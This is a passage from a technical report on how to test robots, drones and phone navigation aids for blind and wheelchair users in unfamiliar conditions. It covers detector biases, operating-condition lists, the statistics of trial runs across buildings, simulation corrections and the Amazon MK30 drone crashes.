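| Humanoid robot | 27.5% | 55.8% | 46.5% | 47.0% |
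| Four-legged robot | 4.8% | 47.4% | 41.5% | 54.6% |
| Drone | 13.3% | 64.2% | 56.5% | 90.0% |

Every model gave wheelchair users a fully correct instruction on fewer than 40% of routes. The best result for blind users was about 50%. The only high score was Gemini's 90% for drones, on a simplified task in which the drone stays at one altitude and most obstacles are irrelevant.

A model's success for one kind of user also did not reliably predict its success for another. Qwen3-VL-8B was the best open model for blind users, at 43.6%, but scored only 9.2% for wheelchair users. On 38% of routes, another model, Idefics3, judged the route correctly for a humanoid robot but wrongly for a blind person from the same images.

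Light made less difference than the type of user. Hu and colleagues report one score for each lighting condition, combining the success rates for all five types of user. The best model overall, InternVL3.5, scored 0.43 by day, 0.42 at night, 0.41 in poor visibility and 0.37 at dusk. Four of the seven models did slightly better at night than by day. Five of the seven scored lowest at dusk, but only about an eighth of the scenes in the whole collection are at dusk. Because each score combines results for people and robots, it can't show how much worse the instructions for a blind person become after dark.

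The models were also given the positions of the goal and the obstacle, and hints about the safer side. This may explain why light mattered so little, and it makes the low success rates more worrying, because a phone would have to work out those positions itself. However, the scoring is strict, so an instruction with a slightly wrong number of steps can count as a failure even if it puts no one in danger.

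The researchers set the correct answers from body dimensions and obstacle sizes, and they acknowledge that people with disabilities could improve the answers in borderline cases. They also tested the open models on 30 real routes, where the average success rate for the three users who received instructions ranged from 11% to 23% across models, compared with 19% to 36% in simulation.

### Step length and walking style

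When a roof blocks the satellite signal, many phone guides estimate the user's position from their steps. Klein (2024), in *Pedestrian Inertial Navigation*, describes the usual method. The software takes the total acceleration measured by the phone, subtracts its average and looks for peaks. A peak counts as a step if it is high enough, commonly 1.5 times the standard deviation, and comes long enough after the last one, for instance 0.3 seconds. With a step length s and a walking direction ψ, the new position is

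x_new = x_old + s · cos ψ, y_new = y_old + s · sin ψ.

The simplest estimate of step length uses only the person's height:

s = 0.415 × height for men, 0.413 × height for women.

Another formula, named after Weinberg, uses the highest and lowest acceleration during each step:

s = k · (a_max − a_min)^(1/4).

The factor k differs between people, so each user first walks a known distance D. The software then calculates

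k = D / Σ (a_max − a_min)^(1/4),

where the sum runs over all the steps of that walk.

Klein describes a man 190 cm tall who walked 25.4 m in 26 steps. The height formula estimated his step length at 79 cm, but his steps averaged almost 98 cm, so the formula would have put him about 5 m short of his true position. Two formulas that he had calibrated on himself were off by less than 2%. The example covers only one man walking at a steady pace, so it doesn't show how often a height formula fails this badly.

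A step-length error of 5% puts the user's estimated position off by 15 m after 300 m, unless a map or another signal corrects it. Missing one step in twenty has the same effect. With the tall man's 19% error, the estimate would be 58 m short.

A calibration stops being accurate if the person's walk changes. Suppose a man calibrates his phone, then has a hip operation, and his steps become 30% shorter and softer, with half the range of acceleration. The formula uses the fourth root of that range, so it shortens his steps by only 16%. It therefore overestimates every distance by 20%, or 60 m over a 300 m walk. The softer steps may also produce acceleration peaks too low for the software to count.

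Errors in direction can be a bigger problem than errors in distance. The software can often measure which way the phone points, but it has to estimate separately which way the person is walking. The two directions may differ when someone with a cane in one hand holds the phone at an angle in the other. An uncorrected offset of 3 degrees moves the estimated position almost 16 m to the side after 300 m. Klein also expects large direction errors when people start and stop walking, which a cautious walker in an unfamiliar station may do often.

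Step counting does not work for wheelchair users. The software may record no movement, or count bumps and pushes on the wheels as steps. A sensor on the wheel would measure distance directly. A network that estimates speed from motion data without counting steps could also work, but only if its training data included motion recorded from wheelchairs.

There is little evidence on cane users, guide-dog users and older walkers. In the station trial by Ren and colleagues, the tracker fell behind a woman who walked fast with her guide dog, but it is unclear from that one case whether the dog, the fast pace or both were responsible.

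A developer or buyer can collect better evidence quite cheaply by having each tester walk a measured 100 m at a slow, normal and hurried pace, with their usual cane, dog or walking frame, and then again with several stops. They should keep each person's results separate, because one user's overestimate and another's underestimate can cancel out in an average.

### Which pedestrians detectors miss

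Pedestrians don't choose the system that has to detect them, and they can't calibrate it. A detector draws a box around each person it finds and gives the box a confidence score. Its miss rate is the fraction of people present that it fails to find.

Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on 194,909 images of pedestrians in traffic, from 31 European cities. Existing annotations marked each person's joints and the direction they faced, so software could sort them by posture. With a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of pedestrians on average. These are the average differences in miss rate:

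| Missed more often | Compared with | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Legs straight and close together | Legs apart or a knee bent | 6.8 |
| Both elbows fairly straight | At least one elbow sharply bent | 4.9 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from the front | 3.0 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from behind | 6.3 |
| Hip, knee or ankle hidden | Same joint visible | 21.1 |
| Shoulder, elbow or wrist hidden | Same joint visible | 12.2 |
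| Eye, ear or nose hidden | Same part visible | 4.7 |

People seen from the side are often crossing the road, and people with their legs together are often waiting to cross. Someone behind a parked car usually has their legs hidden. These three groups may overlap, and a person with a hidden ankle is likely to have a hidden knee too, so the differences can't simply be added together.

The choice of detector affected the miss rate more than any of the postures did. Cascade R-CNN missed 5.6% of pedestrians and MGAN 41.9% at the same threshold. Khoshkdahan and colleagues conclude that better detectors are also fairer, which is true if the gap between groups is measured in percentage points. Cascade R-CNN's miss rate was 2.5 points higher for people seen from the side than from behind, compared with 10.1 points for CSP, another detector. But CSP missed 25.1% of pedestrians overall, so the two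 gaps are about equal relative to each detector's overall miss rate.

Raising the confidence threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 increased the miss rate of one version of the detector YOLOv12 from 20% to 62%. A lower threshold finds more people but also produces more false alarms, so a buyer needs to know the miss rate at the threshold the vehicle uses.

Extra training on pedestrians didn't help every group. At a threshold of 0.75, it narrowed this detector's gap between leg positions from 12.6 to 6.8 points but widened its gap between side and back views from 7.7 to 11.5.

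### Age, skin tone and the effect of size and light

Pedestrians' size in the image probably doesn't cause the differences in detection between postures. Distant people appear smaller and are harder to detect, so Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the larger half of the pedestrians, those more than 110 pixels tall. Every difference kept its direction, and the average differences for legs, elbows and viewing direction changed by at most 1.4 points. The researchers didn't separate day from night, so poor light could still explain some of the differences.

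For age and skin tone, the paper relies on earlier work, including a 2019 study by Brandao, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, in which detectors missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. Part of such a difference may come from size. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, an adult 1.7 m tall appears 110 pixels tall at 31 m, but a child 1.1 m tall must be 20 m away to appear the same height. A car at 50 km/h covers that 11 m difference in 0.8 seconds. Comparing children and adults of equal size in the image would show whether the detector has a particular problem with children, but the uncorrected difference is what matters for their safety.

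The evidence on skin tone is harder to interpret. Khoshkdahan and colleagues report that Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) found 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light. But Wilson and colleagues concluded that neither the time of day nor pedestrians being partly hidden explained the difference. Precision also depends on false alarms, so the figure doesn't measure how often people were missed.

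The newer *Bias behind the wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a difference of only 1.19% between women and men overall, but stronger biases at night. It used fewer than 5,000 hand-labelled pedestrians per dataset. The studies disagree about how much light matters, and a difference measured by day may be an underestimate for a vehicle that also drives at night.

None of these figures covers wheelchair users or people with walking frames. A frame, a pushchair or a large suitcase can hide part of the legs, and hiding a leg joint raised the miss rate most. A site test should include such people, both standing and crossing, by day and after dark.

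### Whether people can compensate

Supporters of assistive apps can fairly reply that a success rate for the software alone ignores how people learn a tool's weaknesses and work around them. An 88-year-old man in the NavSight study never looked at the app while walking. He stopped at junctions to scan the scene, then put the phone away. All six participants who carried a cane kept using it, and a cane can find a step that the app has highlighted as pavement. Three participants noticed that obstacles the app couldn't recognise left holes in the highlighted pavement, and used the holes as warnings.

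The app helps less when it fails in the same conditions as the user. Suppose a user overlooks 10% of kerbs and the app misses 30%. If the failures are independent, both miss only 3%. If the app misses every kerb that the user overlooks, both miss 10%, so the app adds nothing. Rain may make these shared misses more common. One participant relied on the app to tell kerb from pavement in the rain, when the two looked alike to her, but she was also one of three participants who found it less accurate in the rain.

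Blind users have fewer ways to notice an error. Garg and colleagues also surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people who use AI to describe images. More than half said they rarely or never checked product descriptions with a sighted person. Only six felt very or extremely confident that they knew why a photo wasn't good enough. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, blind and low-vision participants noticed only about half of an object recogniser's errors, even after repeated attempts. If users of GPT-4.1 also noticed half of its errors, about one in eight descriptions of faulty photos would be wrong without the user knowing.

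People probably miss the errors that sound plausible. If an app identifies a pair of boots as food, the user knows something is wrong. But one respondent's app identified canned pears as canned peaches. The cans feel the same, and her husband is severely allergic to peaches. A walking guidance system that announces the platform next to the correct one makes the same kind of error.

A tester can directly measure how often users notice the app's errors by having it give a few wrong but believable instructions on a safe route, with a sighted companion close by. The tester should record the share of errors that users notice before they would have reached a hazard. Participants should agree beforehand to a test that includes deliberate errors, without knowing when they will come.

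Pedestrians can do even less about a detector's errors, because they get no warning when a car has failed to detect them. A sighted adult may see that the car isn't slowing down and step back, but a small child may not understand the danger, and a blind person may not hear a quiet electric car in time.

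## Choosing test conditions, sites and the number of runs

Checking the sensors and models one by one shows where a system is weak, but not how often the whole system will fail. For that, a tester has to run it under conditions like those at the buyer's own sites, and do so often enough for the result to mean something. A sensible order of work is:

1. List the operating conditions at the places of use.
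2. Estimate how often each one occurs.
3. Mark those that the developer has never tested.
4. Choose sites that the developer has not used.
5. Write down what will count as a failure.
6. Change one factor at a time, then two together.
7. Make the difficult conditions more severe until the system fails.
8. Report the result for each condition separately.

### Lists of operating conditions

Testers can start from the vehicle industry's standard lists of conditions. One is in the international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), which is mainly for vehicles that drive themselves only under certain conditions. Its three main groups are scenery (things that stay in place, such as roads, junctions and tunnels), environmental conditions (including weather, light and radio connections) and dynamic elements (including traffic and the vehicle's own speed).

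ISO also distinguishes the conditions a vehicle is designed for from its target operational domain, the conditions it will meet where someone wants to use it. A buyer can list the target conditions and compare them with the developer's list of design conditions. Any condition found only on the buyer's list needs a test, a restriction or some other safeguard. ISO considers it important to test outside the design conditions too, because people may use a vehicle in conditions it wasn't designed for. So a delivery robot that can't climb stairs should still be tested near the top of a staircase.

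The British standards body BSI published an earlier list, PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020). BSI withdrew that edition in March 2025, and the current one, *PAS 1883:2025* (2025), is a guide to applying the ISO standard. The old edition's examples are still useful. In one, for a trial of automated vehicles in a London park, the limits were rain of 10 mm per hour and wind of 15 m/s, with no potholes or loose surfaces allowed. Numbers define such limits much better than words, since BSI's category "heavy rain" covers 7.6 to 50 mm per hour.

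Lists of conditions written for vehicles are too coarse for indoor use. BSI has a single category between night (less than 1 lux) and day (more than 2,000 lux), so a bright office at 500 lux and a gloomy basement at 5 lux are classed the same. A better starting point for ground robots is the American standards organisation ASTM's *Standard Practice for Documenting Environmental Conditions for Utilization with A-UGV Test Methods* (2019). It has five levels of light, with boundaries at about 1, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 lux, and also lists glass walls, drop-offs, wire fences and moving doors. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Documenting Environmental Conditions* (2025), covers more kinds of robot and adds stairs.

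*ARGOS* (2026), a study of safety requirements for robots, gives measurable limits for household conditions. Low light means less than 50 lux at floor level, and a raised threshold is between 1.5 and 5 cm high. Steam counts if it blocks more than half of the light over one metre at 850 nanometres, which is near the wavelength many infrared depth cameras use.

The eight main headings in ASTM's list don't include people, sound or satellite reception. A tester of an indoor robot or a walking aid has to add them, and a suitable list might look like this:

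| Attribute | Indoor delivery robot | Phone guide for a blind walker |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Lux at floor level, patches of sun, lamps facing the camera | Lux at the height of the phone, direction of the sun |
| Surfaces | Glass, mirrors, bare walls, wet or polished floors | Kerbs, steps, platform edges, wet paving |
| Layout | Longest plain corridor, repeated doors, narrowest gap | Width of the path, distance to the nearest similar entrance |
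| People | Number within 5 m, children, wheelchair users | Number within 5 m, people crossing the path |
| Position signals | Age of the building survey, dead beacons | Satellite signal strength, age of the map |
| Sound | Noise and echo, if people speak to the robot | Noise, echo, the user's accent |
| Device and user | Height of the sensors, load, software version | Where the user carries the phone, pace, cane or guide dog |

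An entrance should be listed separately in the test record. ASTM calls an environment transitional if it differs from place to place and dynamic if it changes over time. It asks for a separate report form for each set of conditions, and it defines a transition distance over which one condition changes to the next. If the light falls from 20,000 to 300 lux over 3 m, a robot moving at 1 m/s has three seconds to adapt, and one moving at 0.5 m/s has six. The test record should therefore include the transition distance and the robot's speed.

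### A delivery robot from pavement to lobby

The tester can estimate how often each condition occurs by combining delivery times with weather records and a few days of counting people in lobbies. A short log can miss rare conditions. If a condition occurs on 2% of deliveries, there is a 36% chance that a log of 50 deliveries won't include it.

Testers should record the number of people around the robot on every run, because the name of a site is a weak guide to how crowded it will be. *Deploying SICNav in the Field* (2025) reports that crowds around a robot on a Munich university campus averaged 2.5 people indoors, 2.7 on pavements and 3.1 in the centre of the campus, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.0. Crowd size varied far more within each area than between areas.

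This table shows what the first three steps might produce for a robot that carries parcels along a pavement and into the lobbies of blocks of flats. All the figures are invented.

| Condition | Definition | Share of deliveries | Developer's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry pavement by day | Above 2,000 lux, no rain | 65% | 400 runs |
| Wet pavement after dark | Below 100 lux, standing water | 12% | None |
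| Bright street to dim lobby | Light falls at least 30-fold within 5 m | 30% | None |
| Sliding glass door | Door moves as the robot approaches | 45% | 20 runs, one building |
| Quiet lobby | Fewer than 3 people within 5 m | 80% | 40 runs, one building |
| Busy lobby | 3 or more people within 5 m | 20% | None |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one delivery can include several conditions. The developer already has plenty of runs on dry pavements by day, so another hundred would add very little. Wet pavements after dark account for only 12% of deliveries, but a robot that makes 50 deliveries a day would meet them about six times a day. Conditions with no earlier tests should get most of the new runs, and those where a failure could injure someone should get more runs than their share of deliveries suggests. The tester can correct for this uneven allocation afterwards by weighting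 the failure rate in each condition by that condition's share of use.

### Sites and the failure criterion

Developers adjust a system until it works at the sites they have, as with the lidar thresholds that suited one tunnel and failed in another. A test at those sites will therefore probably overstate how well the system works elsewhere. The tester should list the buildings where the robot is going to work and choose test sites from the list at random, because choosing by convenience tends to favour new, step-free buildings with a helpful caretaker.

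Some systems need a survey of a building before they can work there. For these, the developer should survey the new buildings exactly as it would for a customer, and then make no further adjustments. Keeping a few buildings in reserve also helps, because once the developer has used a failure in one building to correct the software, a later pass there is much weaker evidence that the system will work in unfamiliar buildings.

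In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026) describe how a panel of specialists in robotics, human-robot interaction, safety and economics assessed three robots that cleaned a park, cleaned a pedestrian underpass and helped visitors in a public library. Before each phase, the panel agreed on measurements, test procedures and limits for passing, which it revised between phases. The panel concluded that different uses need different measurements, but that safety should always be measured.

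For the delivery robot, a run could count as a failure if the robot touches a person or an object, enters the roadway, needs help or a restart, stands still for two minutes, or leaves the parcel at the wrong door. The tester should note which of these happened, since a robot that is often late and one that sometimes hits people need different responses. Runs that an attendant stops to prevent a collision also count as failures, because leaving them out would remove some of the most dangerous cases from the result.

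Standard test objects make some of these criteria easier to repeat. According to Memmesheimer and colleagues, one industrial standard for laser scanners specifies cylinders and cones the size of human bodies and limbs, some with a black surface that reflects only 1.8% of the light, about as much as black corduroy trousers. But they note that industrial standards assume healthy adult workers who know the risks. Children also use lobbies, so the tester should add a smaller object and one lying on the floor.

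### Combining factors and raising the severity

Changing one factor at a time shows which factor caused a failure, provided everything else stays the same. It can't show how factors combine, and in the five-factor driving study the combined effect of several factors wasn't simply the sum of their separate effects. BSI advises developers to consider combinations such as heavy rain with a strong wind.

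Testing every combination soon becomes impossible. With k factors that each have a normal and a difficult setting, there are 2^k combinations, but only

1 + k + k(k − 1)/2

of them have at most two difficult settings. For six factors that is 22 instead of 64. If even 22 is too many, the tester can start with pairs that affect the same sensor, such as low sun and a glass door, or a wet floor and dim light. Factors that affect different sensors can also interact, for instance when a crowd blocks the lidar just as the camera loses its view in the dark, so a few pairs chosen at random are a useful addition.

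For the worst conditions, the tester then increases the severity until the robot fails, for example by dimming the lobby lights in steps. The bisection search used on camera trackers can find the failure point in only a few trials. Dummies should replace people in these runs. The results show how much margin the robot has, but they belong in a separate table because including them in the failure rate would overstate how often the robot fails in normal use.

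### What sixty runs without a failure show

Suppose the robot completes 60 runs in one condition and never fails. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^60. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%.

A robot that fails in 4.9% of runs still has about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 60 runs without a failure. For any other number of runs, dividing 3 by that number gives a quick estimate of the failure rate that leaves the same chance.

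The same formula gives the number of runs needed. To show a success rate of at least R with confidence C, the robot has to complete

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

runs without a failure, rounded up. In its test of how reliably robots dock, ASTM (2021) leaves R and C to whoever requests the test. ASTM also sets a minimum of 29 successes in a row, which is what the formula gives for a 90% success rate and 95% confidence. For 99% the robot would need 299 runs, and for 99.9% it would need 2,995. A buyer who wants fewer than one failure in a thousand deliveries can't realistically get that assurance from a site trial.

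A tester can easily abuse such a rule by starting again after every failure. A robot that fails on 10% of its runs has only a 5% chance of passing 29 in a row on the first attempt. With restarts, the robot will eventually pass, after about 200 runs on average. The tester must report every run and should fix the number of runs in advance, though special sequential methods allow early stopping. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes one that reduced the number of trials by up to 32% without more errors.

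Published bounds can also follow different conventions. After 20 successes in 20 trials, *Physical AI* gives a lower bound of 83.2% on the success rate, while the formula above gives 86.1%. Both are correct, but the survey uses a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the formula allows the full 5% at the lower end.

Small samples are even less informative when some runs fail. *RoboLab* (2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, puts the uncertainty for a success rate near 50% at about ±30 percentage points with 10 trials and ±10 points with 100. Comparing two products takes even more trials. According to *Physical AI*, a test needs about 356 independent trials of each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 70%.

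Measuring performance on each run, rather than recording only success or failure, can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, describes a comparison in which establishing a difference between two systems took 80 trials using successes and failures, but only 18 using graded scores for progress. Someone testing a delivery robot could record how close it came to an obstacle on each run. If the robot often came within 2 cm of a door frame without touching it, these distances would reveal a risk of collision even though the robot had passed every run.

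### Why more buildings help more than more runs

All these bounds assume independent runs. Twenty runs in one lobby share the same glass, floor and door, so if the robot succeeds once, it will probably succeed again. Statisticians measure this similarity with the within-building correlation r. It is 0 if outcomes in the same building are no more alike than outcomes in different buildings, and 1 if all runs in a building have the same outcome.

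If single outcomes have the variance v, the average of m runs in one building has the variance

(v/m) · (1 + (m − 1)r).

If m runs in the same building each have variance v, and any two have correlation r, the variance of their mean is (v/m) × (1 + (m − 1)r), compared with v/m for independent runs. Dividing the number of runs by the factor 1 + (m − 1)r, called the design effect, gives the equivalent number of independent runs. Take 60 runs without a failure, 20 in each of three buildings, and assume that r is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 60 runs provide as much information as 60/4.8 = 12.5 independent ones. The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate rises from 4.9% to 1 − 0.05^(1/12.5), or about 21%.

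The same calculation for other ways of spreading the runs, again with no failures and r = 0.2, gives:

| Buildings | Runs in each | Total runs | Effective number | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 60 | 12.5 | 21% |
| 3 | 200 | 600 | 14.7 | 18% |
| 6 | 10 | 60 | 21.4 | 13% |
| 12 | 5 | 60 | 33.3 | 8.6% |
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 60 | 4.9% |

Making ten times as many runs in the same three buildings lowers the bound by only 3 points, while spreading the original 60 runs over 12 buildings lowers it by more than 12 points. Extra runs in a lobby mostly provide information about that lobby. Suppose the robot fails in every building that has a revolving door. If three randomly chosen buildings have none, up to 63% of all the buildings could still have one (1 − 0.05^(1/3)), no matter how often the robot visits those three. With 12 buildings, the limit is 22%.

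The 21% is a rough figure because the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing no failures. Two more detailed models with the same correlation give different bounds. If failure rates vary smoothly from building to building, following a beta distribution, the bound is about 13%. If the robot never fails in some buildings and fails on about 40% of runs in the rest, the bound is about 26%. The 4.9% figure is far too optimistic under either model.

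The correlation of 0.2 is also an assumption. With 0.05 the bound for three buildings would be 9%, and with 0.5 it would be 41%. A test without failures can't be used to estimate the correlation, since every run has the same outcome. The tester can get a rough idea by checking whether measurements such as position error differ more between buildings than within them. They probably will, given how much the navigation model GNM's results varied between indoor sites.

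Other fields of robotics have the same difficulty. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* counts objects rather than attempts as evidence that a robot hand can grasp unfamiliar things. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a set of simulated factory tasks, warns against treating consecutive jobs as independent when each depends on the state left by earlier ones. It adds that the usual statistical corrections can be unreliable when there are few groups, which could affect a test run in only three buildings.

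Testing in another building costs more than doing extra runs in the same one, because someone has to get permission and travel there. But adding buildings lowers the bound so much faster than adding runs that five runs in each of 12 buildings are usually a better use of the money than 20 in each of three. A few repeats per building are still useful, because they show whether a failure there was a fluke.

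### Reporting each condition

Suppose the tester does 60 runs with the delivery robot in each of the six conditions, split evenly across 12 buildings. The robot fails in four of the 360 runs, a rate of only 1.1%. But all four failures occur when it moves from a bright street into a dim lobby, so the failure rate in that condition is 6.7%. All four also occur in the same two buildings, where the robot fails in four of its ten runs in that condition.

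The report should give the number of runs, buildings and failures for each condition, and the number of failures in each building, so that a buyer whose entrances resemble the two bad ones can see the problem. The tester should also state how many bounds the report contains. With six separate 95% bounds, the chance that at least one is too low can be as high as 30%. Using 99% bounds reduces that chance to at most 6%, but raises the bound for 60 independent runs without a failure from 4.9% to 7.4%.

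### Predicting results elsewhere from familiar scores

Testing at a dozen new sites is expensive, but there is some evidence that the developer's own results can predict the outcome. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared how well many models did in-distribution, on data resembling their training data, and out-of-distribution, on data that differed from it. The two scores were strongly correlated for several collections of photographs, for satellite images and wildlife camera pictures, and for a task of estimating the position of objects. The correlation also held across different model designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training.

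Such a line predicts which model will do better in the new environment, but a model's score there may still differ from its old one. For example, if three detectors find 80%, 85% and 90% of pedestrians on familiar streets and 50%, 60% and 70% in stations, the correlation is perfect, and a fourth that finds 95% on the streets should find about 80% in stations. It would then miss about 20% of pedestrians in stations, compared with 5% on the streets, and nobody could predict this without first testing the other three in stations.

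Miller and colleagues themselves reported exceptions to this finding, with weaker correlations for some artificially degraded photographs and for classifying tissue samples. In their mathematical model, the correlation depends on how the spread of the data changes, so there is no reason to expect a linear relationship for every kind of shift. Most of their tests involved classifying images, whereas a navigation system can also make its own situation worse by steering off course.

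More recent results for navigation and speech are mixed. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of camera trackers, scores from familiar conditions correctly predicted the order of three trackers on the recordings with changing light, but greatly understated the leader's margin over the second, which grew from 3 cm to almost 19 cm.

In other cases the ranking did not hold either, as with camera trackers in fog at night and speech systems in loud chatter. Scores from familiar conditions cannot be used to rank systems that all reach 100%, as three of the driving networks did in their training condition.

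The 2021 result describes a trend across many models, so these cases don't refute it. But a buyer usually has to choose between a few products with similar scores, and the scatter around the trend line can easily be larger than the differences between them. Scores from familiar environments are good enough for rejecting a clearly bad product, but even a small trial in new buildings is better evidence for choosing among the rest.

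### Simulation and field trials

Simulation can provide thousands of runs for little money. A tester can change only the light, repeat exactly the same approach to a door, or put a simulated child in the robot's path without risk. This makes simulation much better than a field trial for finding which factors matter and where failure begins. But a simulation contains only what somebody thought to model. If the simulated glass doesn't reflect pillars, for example, the tests can't show whether the robot would mistake a reflection for a real pillar.

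A simulated success rate is therefore poor evidence of the real one, as the tests of instruction-following robots showed. Simulating a thousand lobbies also doesn't make up for having few buildings if the same software generates every lobby from the same few parts.

Testers can combine the two kinds of evidence by repeating each real run in simulation. The simulated average then gets a correction from the pairs:

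estimated success = average of all simulated runs + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs.

If a robot succeeds in 92% of 5,000 simulated runs, and in 80% of the paired real runs but 90% of their simulated copies, its estimated real-world success rate is 92 − 10 = 82%. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) aims to get valid confidence intervals in this way from a few real tests and many simulated ones.

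The gain from pairing real and simulated runs depends on whether the simulated robot fails in the same places as the real one. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a study in which pairing saved up to a quarter of the real trials when real and simulated results were closely correlated, and none when the correlation was near zero. The correction helps only if the differences within pairs vary less than the real results. When real and simulated results have equal variance and correlation ρ, the variance of the differences is 2(1 − ρ) times that of the real results, so ρ must be above 0.5. The method also assumes that the tester draws the real environments independently, and twenty runs in one lobby don't meet that condition.

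A failure in simulation is more useful than a pass, because the tester can try to reproduce it with the real robot in an hour or two. A field trial, unlike a simulation, includes problems that nobody foresaw, but the weather may not suit the test and a rare condition may never occur. Memmesheimer and colleagues moved their robots from controlled settings to public operation over three years, and found that more realistic surroundings brought difficulties that uniform measurements only partly captured.

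For the delivery robot, simulation could narrow 22 combinations to the six or seven that cause the most failures. The tester could then test those in a closed lobby with dummies, and finally run deliveries in occupied buildings with an attendant close enough to press the stop button. Only the deliveries in occupied buildings should count towards the failure rate that the buyer relies on.

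## Adapting the system or restricting where it is used

Suppose a trial shows that a delivery robot often fails when moving between a bright street and a dim lobby. The right remedy depends on whether its sensors failed to capture the information it needed or its model processed that information incorrectly. If the sensors did not capture it, the robot needs another sensor, markers in the building, or a restriction on where it operates. New data or adaptation may fix the problem if the error came from the model.

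The sensor and the model can both contribute to the same failure. The camera may record only black images for the first second in the lobby, and no model can interpret those. If the robot still steers towards the wall once the images are clear, further training could correct that part of the failure.

### Sensors with different weaknesses

A second sensor helps most if it still works where the first one fails. In the San Francisco trial by Dubiner and colleagues, adding motion sensors and a street map raised the share of footsteps placed on the correct pavement from 47% to 80%, because tall buildings don't disturb an accelerometer.

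Some systems go further and let several sensors vote. Suppose each of three sensors wrongly reports a landing on 1% of a drone's flights, and the software accepts a landing when two agree. If the errors are independent, the chance of a false landing is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.03%, with p = 0.01,

which is about 34 times lower than with one sensor. But if a tenth of each sensor's errors come from a cause that affects all three at once, the chance is about 0.12%, only 8 times lower. Shared causes therefore matter more than the number of sensors.

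In December 2024, two Amazon delivery drones crashed at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, because wrong lidar readings led their software to register them as landed. Both were MK30s, Amazon's newest model. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's account, reports that the first drone had dropped its package and returned to its landing pad when it cut power to all six propellers at 66 m. The second cut power four minutes later at 56 m.

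Amazon left squat switches off the MK30. The previous model, the MK27, had two of these metal prongs underneath, which were pushed in on touchdown. According to one of Bloomberg's unnamed sources, the MK27's software confirmed a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed. Nothing would press the prongs at 66 m, so under that rule a wrong lidar reading alone could not have stopped the propellers.

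Amazon called the report misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that the old system would have prevented the crashes. It also said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors. The case for the switches is still strong because a metal prong shares none of the lidar's weaknesses, although switches can jam and nobody has published a test of the MK30 with them fitted. A second lidar running the same software would have been a poor substitute, since two drones made the same mistake within minutes of each other.

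The role of rain is disputed. According to Bloomberg, documents from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents in the United States, showed that a software update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain. Amazon also reportedly linked the software fault to light rain, according to Engadget's *Amazon puts its drone deliveries on hold following two crash incidents*. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the final NTSB report found there was no rain in the area that day.

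The NTSB's record for one of the two drones, number WPR25LA063, doesn't settle the question. The version reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update" and doesn't mention rain. It lists the weather as suitable for visual flight, but that category depends on visibility and cloud, so there could still have been drizzle. The accounts are consistent about the software, and that finding is more useful to a buyer because it shows that an update can invalidate earlier test results even if the sensors and the site stay the same.

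After Amazon began flying in the Arizona desert, it discovered that its sensors also had trouble with dust. It stopped commercial deliveries in January 2025, changed the altitude system and resumed in April. It said that the crashes weren't the main reason for the pause. Correcting the sensor problem after launch therefore interrupted service for about three months.

If a building has too few features for a robot to track its position, the owner can add some. In the plain corridor described earlier, a flat board facing along the corridor would give a lidar something to measure its forward movement against. If 100 laser points hit the board, they would provide far more information about that movement than the false information from noisy wall points. A printed marker of known size can do the same for a camera and also correct its distance scale. Boards and markers are cheap, but they need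 a permanent place where people won't cover them, and the robot's position will be wrong if a caretaker moves one without updating the map. Radio beacons and other indoor positioning equipment need similar care.

### Recording data at the new site

If the model misreads good sensor data, the developer can record examples at the new site, label them correctly and continue training the model on them. This is the most direct remedy, and the only one that reliably works when the same input means something different at the new site, because the labels supply the new meaning.

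The conditions a developer records may matter more than the number of recordings. In the driving tests by Mallak and Maalouf, adding night drives in the country improved one network's performance in the city by day. The improvement was about twice as large as the overall improvement another network got from nearly tripling the number of summer recordings. The two networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that buyers should ask which conditions a developer's data cover before giving weight to the amount.

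Labelling usually takes the most time. Ten minutes of video at 30 images a second contains 18,000 images, and labelling them all at 30 seconds each would take 150 hours. Labelling one image for every two seconds of video takes only 2.5 hours, and little is lost because neighbouring images are almost identical.

Training on the new site can make the model worse at the old ones, so developers usually mix old and new data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, analyse a training method that minimises

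α × error on new data + (1 − α) × error on old data.

With only a few new images, a high α makes the model learn incidental details of those images, such as a delivery trolley that happened to be in the lobby that day. A low α leaves the model close to its old behaviour. The tester should keep some new buildings out of the training data and repeat the earlier tests after training.

### Varied simulation

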